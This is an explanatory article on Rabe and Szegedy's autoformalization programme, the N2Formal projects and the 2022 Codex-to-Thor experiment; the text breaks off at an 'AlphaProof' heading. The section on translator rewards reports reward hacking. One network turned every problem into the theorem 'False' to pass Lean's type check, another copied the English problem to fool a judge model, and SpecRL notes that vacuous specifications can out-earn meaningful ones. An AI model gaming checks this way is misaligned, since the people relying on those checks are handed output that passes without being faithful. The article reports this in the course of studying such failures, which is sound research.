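# Markus Rabe's case for autoformalization as a route to AI doing mathematics

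## Who is Markus Rabe, and what is autoformalization?

In 2021 Markus Rabe and Christian Szegedy, two computer scientists at Google, argued in the paper *Towards the Automatic Mathematician* that an AI could learn to do mathematics by translating what mathematicians write into a language a computer can check. They expected this to happen much sooner than most experts did.

That translation is called autoformalization when a program does it without human help. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which Rabe and Szegedy co-wrote, defines it as the automatic translation of natural-language mathematics into formal specifications and proofs.

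### Informal and formal mathematics

Informal mathematics is mathematics as people write it in papers and textbooks, a mixture of words and symbols in which the author leaves out whatever the reader can supply. Take the statement "n(n+1) is even for every natural number n". A textbook might prove it in one line: n and n+1 are consecutive, so one of them is even, so the product is even. Nobody would object to this proof, but it doesn't explain why one of two consecutive numbers must be even, or why one even factor makes the whole product even. Most readers fill both gaps without noticing them.

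A formal language has no room for such gaps. Its grammar is as strict as that of a programming language, and every step must follow from fixed rules or from a theorem that already has a proof. A proof assistant is a program in which people write statements and proofs in such a language, and which checks every step. Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light are all proof assistants. In Lean, with the help of its community library Mathlib, the example looks like this:

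```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact h.mul_right (n + 1)
  · exact (h.add_odd odd_one).mul_left n
```

The first line is the statement. It declares that n is a natural number (ℕ) and states that the product is even. The library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The other three lines are the proof. Lean begins with the statement as its only goal. The second line splits this goal into two cases, using a library theorem that every natural number is even or odd. The third line proves the case where n is even, using the theorem that an even number times anything is even. The fourth proves the case where n is odd. An odd number plus 1 is even, so n+1 is even, and therefore so is the product.

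At each line, Lean looks up the theorem used there and checks that its conditions hold and that its conclusion fits the goal. Once no goals remain, Lean accepts the proof. Swapping the last two lines would cause an error, because the theorem about even factors does not apply to an odd n.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check that the formal statement means what the original sentence meant. Suppose a careless translator had written, in Lean, "there is a natural number n for which n(n+1) is even". Lean would accept a very short proof of this (take n = 0), but the textbook's claim was about every n. A translation that keeps the original meaning is called a *faithful* translation.

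People can write formal proofs by hand, but the work is slow. A neural theorem prover is a neural network that automates the work by proposing proof steps, such as the split into even and odd above. The proof assistant runs each proposed step and returns either the new goals or an error. The prover usually tries several steps at each goal, so the attempt branches into a tree. The search succeeds when one set of branches leaves no goal open. The network can be wrong most of the time and still find proofs, because the proof assistant rejects every invalid step.

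The drawback is computing time. Jason Rute (2020), in *Papers on Neural Conjecturing*, a discussion on the Lean community's public chat, pointed out that a very good network could be slow and still be useful, since it would need to explore few branches. He did not think the field had reached that point.

A neural theorem prover starts from a formal statement. Autoformalization produces that statement, translating the textbook's sentence into the first line of the Lean example. In its full form, it also translates the textbook's proof into the other lines. An older way to narrow the gap is to have the human author write in a restricted form of English. The 2021 programme of CADE, the International Conference on Automated Deduction, included one such system, Isabelle/Naproche, which checks proofs written in a "controlled natural language" close to ordinary mathematical prose, complete with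 the usual typesetting commands. This works for authors who are willing to learn the restricted language, but it doesn't help with the existing papers and textbooks that Rabe and Szegedy wanted a machine to read.

### From verification to Google

Rabe came to mathematics from verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that hardware and software meet their specifications. dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, lists his work under *Markus N. Rabe* starting in 2010, including a 2016 thesis at Saarland University on controlling the flow of information in programs. Much of this early work came out of Bernd Finkbeiner's group. Some of it dealt with hyperproperties, requirements that can be tested only by comparing several runs of a program. For example, a change in a secret input should never affect the public output.

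Rabe and Leander Tentrup also wrote CAQE (2015), a solver for logical formulas that combine true-or-false variables with "for all" and "there exists". CAQE is a *certifying* solver, meaning that it produces evidence along with its answer, which another program can check. In the 2021 proposal, a neural network takes the solver's place, and a separate program again does the checking.

The first machine learning paper on the list is from 2018, by Gil Lederman, Rabe and Sanjit Seshia, on using deep reinforcement learning to guide automated reasoning. By 2019 Rabe was publishing with Szegedy and others at Google, in the group that became known as N2Formal, which worked on turning natural-language mathematics into formal mathematics. In her doctoral dissertation, *Automating the Formal Verification of Software*, Emily First (2023) thanks him for being "a great manager" during her time with the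 team, when they worked on a system that generates whole proofs at once. He also kept up his connection with Finkbeiner's group, and in 2021 published with its members on neural networks for temporal logic and circuit design. The group's alumni page, CISPA's *Dr. Markus N. Rabe*, lists Anthropic as his current employer.

Rabe has published many papers, but only two deal directly with autoformalization, the 2021 paper he wrote with Szegedy and the 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues, who included both Rabe and Szegedy. Rabe therefore made his case for autoformalization jointly with others.

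### What N2Formal had built by 2021

The group's first large project was *HOList* (Loos, Rabe and colleagues, 2019), open-source software that lets a learning program practise proving theorems in the proof assistant HOL Light. The group built it with reinforcement learning in mind, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. Here, the system earns a reward for a proof that passes the check. The program receives a goal and chooses a tactic (a command such as "split into cases"), together with any earlier theorems the tactic needs. It then gets back new goals or a failure.

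HOL Light was a good choice because its library already included basic calculus and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The group built a benchmark from this material and released its own neural theorem prover, DeepHOL, alongside it.

The obvious way to train such a prover is by imitation, in which the network learns to predict the steps people took in existing formal proofs. Kshitij Bansal, Sarah Loos, Rabe and Szegedy tried to do without this in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019). The hard part is choosing which earlier theorems to use from the thousands in a library. A prover that has never seen a human proof will mostly choose useless ones and fail, leaving it no successes to learn from. The group therefore added to the prover's choices some theorems that a standard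 text-search formula rated as similar to the goal, which gave it enough early successes to start learning. It outperformed provers trained only on human proofs and came close to one trained on both human proofs and its own attempts. This is probably the most important early result for the later argument, because people have written formal proofs for only a small part of mathematics.

Skip-tree training was the project on which Rabe was first author. The paper appeared in June 2020 as *Language Modeling for Formal Mathematics*, by Rabe, Dennis Lee, Bansal and Szegedy, and came out the next year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, under a title that used the new name. The method hides part of a formula and trains a network to restore it. Given

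(x + (y + z)) = ___ + z

the network should produce x + y. Language models for English had trained on similar fill-in-the-blank exercises, but they blanked out single words or arbitrary runs of words. As Rute explained at the time, finding the beginning and end of a whole clause in an English sentence is hard, whereas in a formula the brackets mark every complete sub-expression. The group could therefore always hide a complete one. To make the exercise harder, they also picked a second sub-expression and covered it up wherever it occurred, without asking for it back.

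They then tested the network on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. One was to work out the types in a formula, that is, which symbols stand for numbers, which for functions, and so on. Even with every type hidden, the network was right more than 90% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary algorithms already infer types. Rute took the exercise as a test of the language model, not as an attempt to compete with those algorithms.

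The more interesting tasks had no single right answer. When a theorem was missing an assumption, the network often supplied the one a human had written. Sometimes it made the theorem trivial by assuming something false or by assuming the conclusion. Starting from a blank formula, it produced conjectures, many of them false or already in the library, and a few true and moderately useful. The group ran DeepHOL on the new statements to see which ones it could prove.

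Rute called it a "glaring omission" that the group had not used the network to predict proof steps. Szegedy replied that they had done so months earlier but needed to do more work before publishing. In the same discussion, Rabe agreed that the paper was "only a first step".

HOList, the imitation-free prover and skip-tree training all used statements that people had already entered into HOL Light. They gave the group a checker that a network could practise against, evidence that a prover could improve without human proofs to copy, and a sign that a network could learn a fair amount about formulas from the formulas alone. None of them used English text, and the group still needed a way to translate it into formal mathematics.

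### Who gave the talks

Several members of the group gave talks on this programme, so the talks are easy to credit to the wrong person. Szegedy spoke for the group on autoformalization in 2020. A post by Rute (2020), *CICM Machine Learning and Theorem Proving Session*, announced Szegedy's invited talk of 29 July 2020, "A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence". Szegedy also gave the talk on autoformalization that September at AITP, the yearly conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving. He returned to the subject near Paris in May 2022, in *Deep Learning for Formal Reasoning* (Szegedy, 2022). Wu presented the 2022 paper that November, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, 2022).

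Rabe gave two invited talks in 2021. The first, *From Hammer to Scalpel*, covered progress in automated theorem proving and was given at an ICLR workshop on the role of mathematical reasoning in general AI. The conference's page for the talk has a slot for a video but no abstract.

The second was an hour-long invited talk at CADE on 15 July. The programme lists it as "Towards the Automatic Mathematician", with an abstract but no speaker, and the paper of that name has two authors. But Platzer and Sutcliffe (2021), in their preface to the conference proceedings, *Automated Deduction*, name Rabe alone as the speaker, under a different title, "What are the Limits of Neural Networks for Automated Reasoning?" CADE's history of the conference, *The International Conference on Automated Deduction*, also lists Rabe among the four invited speakers, and not Szegedy. So the talk was Rabe's, and its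 title seems to have changed to the more ambitious one in the programme. According to the abstract, the talk would present the group's vision of an "automatic mathematician" and then the main obstacles.

Rabe's part in AITP is less clear. In 2020, Rute mentioned that the slides of Google's talk at the 2019 meeting were online, but did not say who had given it. The 2021 AITP programme lists Rabe as an expected participant and as co-author of two contributions. One of them, with Finkbeiner's group, had a half-hour slot on 6 September. The other, by Szegedy, Rabe and Henryk Michalewski, was about retrieving useful material to help a network write proof steps. The conference accepted it, but it has no slot in the preliminary timetable, so it is not certain that anyone presented it. The call for contributions to the 2022 meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving, AITP 2022* (Urban,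 2022), lists Szegedy on the programme committee but does not list Rabe among the confirmed participants.

Rabe spoke that summer at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. In his abstract, published in the seminar report by Bardin, Jha and Ganesh, *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, he described "astonishing progress" in using large language models for mathematical reasoning. But the models could take in only about a page at a time, while mathematics comes in papers and books. He presented the Memorizing Transformer, a joint project with Wu, Szegedy and DeLesley Hutchins, as a way to let existing language models work through a whole book.

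## Why would translating mathematics teach an AI to do it?

A program learning to prove theorems needs theorems to practise on. Rabe and Szegedy wanted to get them by translating mathematics people have already written. Each translated statement gives the program a new exercise, and a proof assistant can check the proof.

Szegedy made this argument alone before the two of them made it together. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) he thanks Rabe and others as "close collaborators", but he is the only author. Szegedy's manuscript of the paper (2019) already contains the whole chain of reasoning:

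1. People have formalized very little mathematics, while books and papers hold far more. Both the 2020 and the 2021 paper start from this. The biggest formal libraries in 2019 held tens of thousands of theorems each. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken more than 20 person-years, so Szegedy did not expect people to close the gap by hand.
2. A proof assistant can check a machine's output without a human. Both papers rely on this too. The 2021 paper adds the word *grounding* for tying a language model's outputs to an outside check.
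3. Proofs that pass the check become training data. This step comes from Szegedy's paper, and the 2021 paper keeps it.
4. A better prover supports better translation, and better translation gives the prover more to learn from. This is also Szegedy's step, which he called a "positive feedback loop", and the joint paper builds on it.

The group's imitation-free prover was already some evidence for step 3. According to the slides for Szegedy's July 2020 talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (Szegedy, 2020), it solved 56% of a HOL Light benchmark, compared with 50% for a prover trained only on human proofs and 60% for one trained with both methods.

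Machine translation adds a difficulty because a statement can be true without being a faithful translation. Szegedy's answer was that published theorems are nearly always true, so a faithful translation should have a proof, while a garbled one will often be false. If the prover proves a nontrivial statement, the translation is probably faithful.

This is also why he chose mathematics over programming. If a network mistranslates an English description into a program, the program may still run, and the network can't detect the mistake without a correct program for comparison.

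### One turn of the loop

Take the sentence "every prime number greater than 2 is odd". The translator proposes several formal candidates, which in English might read:

- "Every prime number is odd." This is false, because 2 is prime. The prover can refute it with that one example, and the system discards it.
- "Every prime number that is greater than 2 and less than 2 is odd." No such number exists, so the statement is true for an empty reason. The prover succeeds at once and the proof assistant accepts the proof, but the system should discard this candidate as well.
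- "Every prime number greater than 2 is odd." An even number is divisible by 2, and the only prime divisible by 2 is 2 itself, so the statement holds. The system keeps it.

The second candidate is the dangerous one. Szegedy suggested trying to prove each candidate without the mathematics that the source text refers to. The second candidate's proof needs only the contradiction between "greater than 2" and "less than 2". It never uses the meaning of "prime", which strongly suggests a mistranslation. He also distrusted candidates that were very long or repetitive, or that followed trivially from a theorem already in the library. Another check was to translate the candidate back into English and compare it with the original. He did not think these checks were enough, and called the filtering "one of the most critical and weakest" points of his proposal.

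The surviving candidate is useful in three ways. The English sentence and its formal version make a training example for the translator, the formal statement and its proof make one for the prover, and the theorem goes into the library, where later proofs can use it.

Sometimes the prover will run out of time on a correct candidate. The system then learns very little, because it can't tell a hard theorem from a false statement. It can retry the sentence on a later turn, when the prover has improved. A stronger prover can also handle textbook proofs that leave more steps to the reader.

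### The architecture Szegedy proposed

Szegedy did not want to build the loop on direct translation, which he called naive because one misread symbol can ruin a formal statement. He proposed that the translator only work out roughly where the right statement lies, and that a search then look for a true statement nearby.

"Where" refers to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a statement. Training encourages statements with similar meanings to get similar lists, so an embedding works like a position on a map, though one with many more than two dimensions. The design has three networks:

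- The embedding network, *e*, takes a formal statement *s* and gives its position, *e(s)*.
- The translation network, *a*, takes a picture of a page, *p*, and predicts the position of its formal translation, *a(p)*.
- The guidance network, *g*, starts from theorems the system has already proved and chooses reasoning steps that should lead towards *a(p)*.

If *t(p)* is a correct formal translation of the page, the aim of training is

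*a(p) ≈ e(t(p))*

The system isn't given *t(p)*, so it has to look for a proved theorem *s* for which *e(s)* is close to *a(p)*. If *s* isn't trivial, the system treats it as the translation of *p* and trains the translation network on the pair. Suppose the page contains the statement that a + 1 = 1 + a for every real number a, and the library contains x + y = y + x. The guidance network might substitute a for x and 1 for y. The result is close to the predicted position, so the system has a new training pair.

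Every statement the search reaches is already a theorem, because each step derives a true statement from other true statements. The translator can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the right theorem is still the closest one. When a search misses its target, the system can treat the statement it reached as the target, so the guidance network can learn even from failed searches.

The translator reads pictures because mathematical pages are full of formulas and diagrams, which plain text handles badly.

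Szegedy, Lee and colleagues, including Rabe, had tested one part of this plan in *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (2020). They trained networks to predict the embedding a formula would have after a rewriting step, such as turning 3² = 9 into 3 · 3 = 9. They then fed the predicted embedding back in to predict the next step, without giving the network the actual formula. The predictions remained informative for several steps. This suggests that embeddings can carry some mathematical content, but predicting a few rewriting steps is much easier than finding a theorem that matches a page of a textbook.

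The search is probably the hardest part. It works forwards from known theorems, and a deep theorem may be hundreds of steps away from all of them. Szegedy acknowledged that working backwards from a goal is usually easier, and that a practical system could hardly do without it. When Wu and colleagues tried autoformalization in 2022, they had a language model write the formal statements directly, the approach Szegedy had called naive.

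### Why not self-play?

Self-play seems to be an easier way to get an endless supply of exercises. AlphaZero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In mathematics, one network would invent problems and another would try to solve them, without either needing to read anything.

Mathematics has no opponent to keep the learner on topic. In Go, each player must be able to answer any move the other makes, so both keep practising the same game, and the rules determine who has won. The rules of mathematics determine what counts as a proof, but not which theorems are worth proving. An inventor rewarded for stumping the solver can therefore pose problems that are hard but pointless, such as inverting SHA-256, the example Rabe and Szegedy gave.

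SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any message into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a message from its hash. The inventor can pick a random message *m*, compute its hash *h*, and pose the problem "prove that some message has the hash *h*". The inventor already has a short proof, which is to write down *m* and let the proof assistant compute the hash. The solver isn't given *m*. If it guesses at random, each guess has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) of working.

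The inventor now wins every time, and it can make a new problem from every new message. The solver finds no proofs, so it has nothing to learn from. Even if it found one by luck, the answer would not help it with the next hash, let alone with algebra or geometry.

Rewarding the inventor only for problems that the solver can solve some of the time doesn't fix this, because the inventor can reveal most of the message. If it reveals all but 20 bits of *m*, the solver has about a million possibilities to try. If that is still too many, revealing two more bits cuts the number to a quarter. The problems would always be at the right level of difficulty, but the solver would only get better at searching through strings of bits.

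An AI also needs some way to tell which problems are interesting, and Szegedy did not think anyone knew how to define a measure of that. A question that mathematicians thought important a century ago may look trivial to them today. He and Rabe proposed using human writing as the guide. People have already chosen which definitions to study and which theorems to write down, and a system that translates their work gets those choices without needing a formula for them.

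Szegedy granted that a system might still learn through self-play, without autoformalization, if someone found a precise definition of "interesting". But he also saw other obstacles to copying AlphaZero. A mathematician can use any earlier theorem at any step, so the number of possible moves is practically unlimited and keeps growing. A failed proof attempt gives little indication of how close it came, while almost every game of Go has a winner. Mathematics also consists of many loosely connected fields, so skill in one may be of little use in another. Human writing helps with choosing problems, but the prover still faces most of these difficulties.

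### Grounding, access and readable results

Rabe and Szegedy wanted the machine to work with formal mathematics, not just read books, because formal mathematics would ground what it learned. A language model that learns only from text learns what mathematical writing looks like, and it can produce a fluent proof with a false step in the middle. If it must also put its argument into formal language, a proof assistant will catch the false step. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, later recommended formal systems for the same reason, as a source of verification and automatic feedback.

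Szegedy thought a system that worked only with formal mathematics would be simpler but much less useful. People would have to state every question in a formal language instead of writing it as ordinary mathematics, and an expert would have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work on it.

A purely formal system might also invent its own definitions, and Szegedy worried that the result would be "alien mathematics" that nobody could decipher. Starting from human mathematics makes this less likely, because the system and its users share the same concepts. Its proofs could still be unreadable, because a prover can reach a familiar theorem through thousands of tiny steps that no reader could follow. Someone would still have to turn those steps into an explanation.

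### Getting the loop started

Each half of the loop depends on the other, so both must work to some extent before either can improve. Rabe and Szegedy conceded that the loop needs a strong prover before it can start.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the system reads a million sentences and translates 100,000 of them faithfully. If the prover can handle one in ten of those, the system gains 10,000 good training examples. Now suppose that 2% of the 900,000 unfaithful translations are trivially true. The prover will prove these too, adding 18,000 bad examples, so most of what the translator learns from is wrong. A prover that could handle half of the faithful translations would supply 50,000 good examples. It would also prove more of the bad ones, but probably not many more, since even a weak prover can prove the trivial ones. So a weak prover slows the loop down and also fills it with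 bad examples. Szegedy listed this as one way the system could fail, with each round of training making the translations worse.

The translator has a start-up problem of its own, because there were almost no texts that existed in both informal and formal versions. Szegedy had several ideas for getting by:

- People could write a small dictionary linking fewer than a thousand formal definitions to ordinary words. Some would need several entries, such as "orthogonal" and "perpendicular".
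- The book on the proof of the Kepler conjecture labels a few hundred statements that match formal ones. This is too few to train a translator, but enough to test one.
- A simple program could turn formal statements into stilted English and so produce more pairs.
- Two networks could translate in opposite directions, with training rewarding them when a statement survives the round trip. This had worked between human languages without any paired texts.

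A statement can come back from the round trip intact even when the translation is wrong, for example if one network consistently translates "odd" as "even" and the other makes the opposite mistake. Szegedy suggested using the dictionary to keep the two languages aligned, but he called it "highly uncertain" how much paired material the loop would need. Progress was slow at first. Rute (2024) recalled in the Lean community's chat that Szegedy's 2020 talk at AITP had shown how hard the problem was and the "brick walls" the group was running into.

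Larger language models offered a way past the shortage of pairs. A model trained on enough formal and informal mathematics learns a good deal about both before it sees any translations. Models had grown quickly, from 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in Google's BERT-Large in 2018 to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, about 500 times as many, according to Szegedy's 2020 slides. He put training large models on all available mathematics first among his ideas for the future, and large models were also part of his and Rabe's case in 2021. They were a good answer for the translator, but less clearly for the prover, which still had to find proofs that the checker would accept.

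### When the library lacks a definition

Suppose a paper proves a theorem about a kind of object that the formal library doesn't define. Even a translator that reads English well has to write a definition of the object before it can state the theorem formally.

Szegedy saw that this could get awkward. Papers often refer readers to a textbook for "basic terminology", so the system would have to find the textbook, extract the definition and compare it with the library's, which may differ slightly. For example, some authors require every ring (a structure with addition and multiplication) to contain an element that acts like the number 1, and others don't. An author may even use one term in slightly different senses on different pages of a paper and expect the reader to notice.

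A bad definition is harder to catch than a bad theorem. The prover may refute a false theorem, or at least fail to prove it, but a definition has no proof. If the system defines a term wrongly, the proof assistant will accept the definition and then check every theorem about the wrong object. The best warning would be theorems from the paper turning out false or suspiciously easy to prove.

Szegedy's architecture does not solve this problem. He said the system would have to create missing definitions, but none of the three networks writes them, and the forward search can only combine what the library already contains. He did expect exploration to help in an unfamiliar field once the basic concepts were in place, because the first facts about them are usually easy to find. Those facts would give the translator examples to start from. He also suggested letting the translator look up how the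 system had previously translated an ambiguous term.

Even with the right definition in place, the prover has not been trained on any theorems about the new object. Retraining it after every addition would be slow and would take more compute the larger the model. Rabe and Szegedy therefore wanted a prover that could use newly proved theorems without retraining. The group's work on choosing relevant theorems shows how. One network embeds the goal, another embeds each theorem in the library, and a third scores how useful each theorem is likely to be. A new theorem only needs its own embedding before the prover can use it. How well this works depends on how much the new theorem resembles the old ones, and the score may be unreliable if the theorem is full of unfamiliar symbols.

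### Can the exercises run out?

Szegedy wanted a system that could improve indefinitely, but people have written only a finite amount of mathematics. At some point the system will have translated everything it can.

That point is further away than you would expect from counting published theorems. A written proof contains many smaller claims, and each gap between them is another exercise. Even the one-line proof that n(n+1) is even leaves two gaps for the reader to fill. Mathematicians also keep publishing new proofs, and the search in Szegedy's design would prove many statements on its way to a target, including some that nobody had written down.

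To go beyond the literature, the system would have to make its own conjectures. The group's skip-tree network had already produced a few that were true and moderately useful, but Szegedy was unsure whether networks could generate true statements often enough to help. He also imagined a market in which many programs bet on whether conjectures are true and earn rewards for correct bets, proofs and "interesting new conjectures". Someone would still have to decide which conjectures are interesting, which is the problem that led him to reject self-play.

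A system with the literature to work through can therefore postpone the problem of choosing what to study. This may be enough, since by the time it had worked through most of human mathematics, it would have millions of examples of what people find interesting and could try to pick new problems that resemble them. It would be less prepared to recognize a good question unlike any asked before. Szegedy expected mathematicians to keep supplying those questions, as their work shifted from solving problems to posing them and giving the system its general direction.

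## Did the training loop work when it was tried?

Half of the loop worked. From 2022 on, researchers showed that a prover improves when it practises on machine-translated problems. In the best-known experiments, however, the improved prover did not then improve the translator, and Szegedy had counted on that step to keep the loop going.

### Before 2022

The first attempts ran into the shortage of paired texts. Wang, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, trained networks to translate into the language of Mizar, another proof assistant, both with and without paired examples. Wu and colleagues later called the results with pairs interesting, but pointed out that a program had generated the natural-looking "English" half of each pair from Mizar's formal statements. A network can learn to reverse that program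 without learning to handle mathematics as people write it.

Rabe and Szegedy reported in 2021 that methods needing no pairs, such as round-trip training, had not given good results either. One obstacle was the difference in size between the bodies of informal and formal text. Rute recalled in duck_master's thread *autoformalization?* (2021), on the Lean community's chat, that Szegedy had talked a lot about this at AITP in 2020. Round-trip training probably works best when both languages have plenty of text on the same subjects, as English and French do. Formal libraries also had large gaps. Rute knew of none that covered probability theory extensively, so a sentence about probability might have no formal counterpart.

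In the same thread Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who formalizes research mathematics in Lean, said it was "a complete joke" to think a computer would soon understand a modern paper in his field, though he would love to be wrong. In March 2022 a student posting there proposed translating textbook exercises into Lean as a graduation project. Rute warned that this would be "a big deal" if it worked, though he suspected large pre-trained models might change things. Wu and colleagues posted their paper that May.

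### The 2022 experiment

Wu and colleagues used two existing language models to translate, rather than training their own. These were Google's PaLM, in three sizes, and OpenAI's Codex, which specialized in computer code. Each prompt gave the model a few problems in English with their Isabelle versions, then a new English problem to translate. The model translated only the statement, not a proof. Many competition problems ask for a number, so the group added the answer to the question to turn it into a claim to prove.

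In one problem, girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. The formal version states that if n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Codex and the largest PaLM (540 billion parameters) translated the problem correctly, while the two smaller PaLMs (8 and 64 billion) did not. This fits Rabe and Szegedy's expectation that larger models would help with translation.

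Codex also translated a 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Its translation assumes that such a function exists and makes a contradiction the goal, a standard way to state that something doesn't exist. Codex had probably not memorized these translations, because the group found no copies of them on the web and Isabelle's largest archive of proofs could have made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data.

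The group then checked 150 randomly chosen translations by hand, 50 each from algebra, intermediate algebra and number theory. Codex had translated 38 of them perfectly, or 25.3%. It did best in number theory (17 of 50) and worst in intermediate algebra (8 of 50). The others had these faults, often more than one at a time:

| Fault | Number of translations |
|---|---|
| A term not matched to its Isabelle definition | 46 |
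| A function used wrongly | 35 |
| A missing or inconsistent assumption | 26 |
| An incomplete, ill-formed or unclear prompt | 26 |
| An error of syntax or type | 20 |
| No definition of the concept in Isabelle | 15 |
| Other | 9 |

Most of the trouble was with vocabulary. Codex often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum. In another test it made up a name for "linear function" and used it as if Isabelle already defined it, but got it right when the prompt included a problem that explained what a line is.

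Competition problems were the easy case because Isabelle's libraries already define most of the concepts in them. When the group tried a theorem from topology, that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused the product of spaces with other kinds of product. Codex did much better at translating formal statements into English, which is encouraging for round-trip training. It got 29 of 38 more or less right, though the group graded these translations more leniently.

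For the training itself, Codex translated 3,908 competition problems, and 3,363 of the results were well-formed Isabelle statements. The prover was Thor, a network with 700 million parameters that can hand routine steps to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automated proof tool. There were two rounds:

1. Thor proved 782 of the 3,363 statements. The group added these proofs to the human-written ones and retrained Thor on both.
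2. The retrained Thor proved 1,011 statements. The group then went back to the original Thor and trained it on the larger collection.

The researchers tested each version of Thor on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-level problems stated in several proof assistants. Its score on the 244 test problems rose from 29.9% (about 73 problems) to 34.0% (83) after the first round and 35.2% (86) after the second. The paper's abstract gives the rise as 29.6% to 35.2%, but 29.6% was the previous record, set by a different prover. The second round added only about three problems, and two rounds on a fixed set of exercises can't show how long the gains would continue.

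Rute (2022), in the thread *Paper: Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, noted that Stanislas Polu and colleagues had already improved a prover by giving it extra practice problems that people had formalized by hand. Wu and colleagues showed that a language model could do the formalizing.

Provers have improved a great deal since 2022. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* reports 68.4% on miniF2F for a prover with 7 billion parameters. That score is from July 2025 and the model is fairly small, so the best provers can now do at least this well.

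### Why wrong translations still helped

Thor learned from Codex's translations even though about three quarters of them were flawed, because Isabelle checks that a proof is valid, not that the translation is accurate. Suppose a problem is about multiples of 6 and Codex writes 4 instead. If the new statement is true and Thor proves it, the proof is valid and Thor still learns something about divisibility from it. If the statement is false, Thor finds no proof and nothing enters the training set. The main drawback is computing time. Of the 3,920 hours that the experiments took on Google's AI chips, 3,200 went on searching for proofs of the translated statements.

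A translator has no such protection. If English about 6 is paired with a formula about 4, the pair is a wrong example for the translator, even if the proof is valid. Wu and colleagues avoided this danger by never retraining Codex, so its translations could not get worse from bad pairs or better from good ones. The experiment therefore tested only the prover's half of the loop.

Some wrong translations are hard to spot because they copy the original symbol for symbol. Rute raised a case of this kind in duck_master's thread. A textbook might state that (n − m) + m = n for natural numbers n and m, and a translator might write this in Lean:

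```
theorem sub_then_add (n m : ℕ) : (n - m) + m = n
```

There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean makes subtraction on them stop at zero. In Lean 5 − 3 is 2, but 3 − 5 is 0. Now take n = 3 and m = 5:

(3 − 5) + 5 = 0 + 5 = 5

The result should have been 3, so the Lean statement is false. The textbook's author was either assuming that m is no larger than n or allowing intermediate results to be negative. A faithful translation has to add the assumption m ≤ n or declare n and m to be integers.

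The same rule can make a true statement trivial. For example, proving that n² − 10n + 26 ≥ 0 for every natural number n normally requires noticing that the left side equals (n − 5)² + 1. But if Lean does the subtraction in the natural numbers, the left side is always a natural number and so can't be less than 0. The proof then takes one step and never uses the 26. Replacing the 26 with 1 makes the textbook's claim false at n = 5, but the Lean version is still true.

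### What should a translator be rewarded for?

Training a translator by reinforcement learning requires a reward that a computer can calculate. An obvious candidate is Lean's type check, which tests whether a statement is grammatical and its symbols fit together. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a network only for passing this check. The network soon learned to give the same simple answer to every problem. In their example, it turned a problem about complex functions into a theorem consisting only of "False". Every answer passed the check, because Lean lets a user state a theorem and leave the proof for later, but none was a faithful translation. Sorg (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, also found that this reward produces "semantically vacuous" statements.

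Szegedy's design also required a proof, which would have stopped this trick, since "False" has no proof. But a network could then have switched to 1 = 1, so the design needed its filters against trivial statements too. Networks that write specifications (formal descriptions of what a program must do) have the same problem. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that an empty specification that passes can earn more than a meaningful one that fails. Its training method therefore gives no reward for a specification that promises only "true" or that applies only when "false" holds.

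To address this, Huang and colleagues added a second language model as a judge. The translator earned a reward only if Lean accepted its statement and the judge found that it meant the same as the original. With the judge alone, the translator learned to copy the English problem into its answer, which the judge approved about 75% of the time and Lean almost never accepted. With both checks, training on only 859 untranslated problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 4% to 26% on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate theorems. On problems from 14 other textbooks, its score rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, which is still low for the kind of text that Rabe and Szegedy wanted a machine to read.

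A judge that makes mistakes gets less useful the more attempts it sees. The one that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation rejected 79.68% of the wrong translations they tested it with on ProofNet. If a translator makes eight wrong attempts at a problem, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects all eight is

0.7968⁸ ≈ 0.16

At least one wrong translation gets through 84% of the time, so the group gave the judge only the first attempt that Lean accepted. Human reviewers approved 38.8% of a sample of the trained network's translations that had passed Lean's check, while the judge approved 50.4%.

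Sorg combined the type check with two measures of faithfulness to the original meaning. The first compared the output with a human-written formal statement, where one existed. The second compared embeddings and needed no paired texts, similar to Szegedy's plan to match a page and a theorem by their positions in an embedding space. The share of first attempts that passed the type check rose from 17% to 26%, but the gains in faithfulness were modest.

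Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained a network to criticize and revise its own translations, and rewarded accurate criticism as well as a correct final version. The network beat the best earlier systems by an average of 22.6 percentage points on four benchmarks. Experts also checked the human-written formal statements in two of these benchmarks and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F and 38.5% of ProofNet. The best language models correctly judged whether a translation was faithful 85.8% of the time. A translator trained to satisfy such a judge may learn some of its mistakes, and there is no perfect set of human translations to correct them with.

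### AlphaProof

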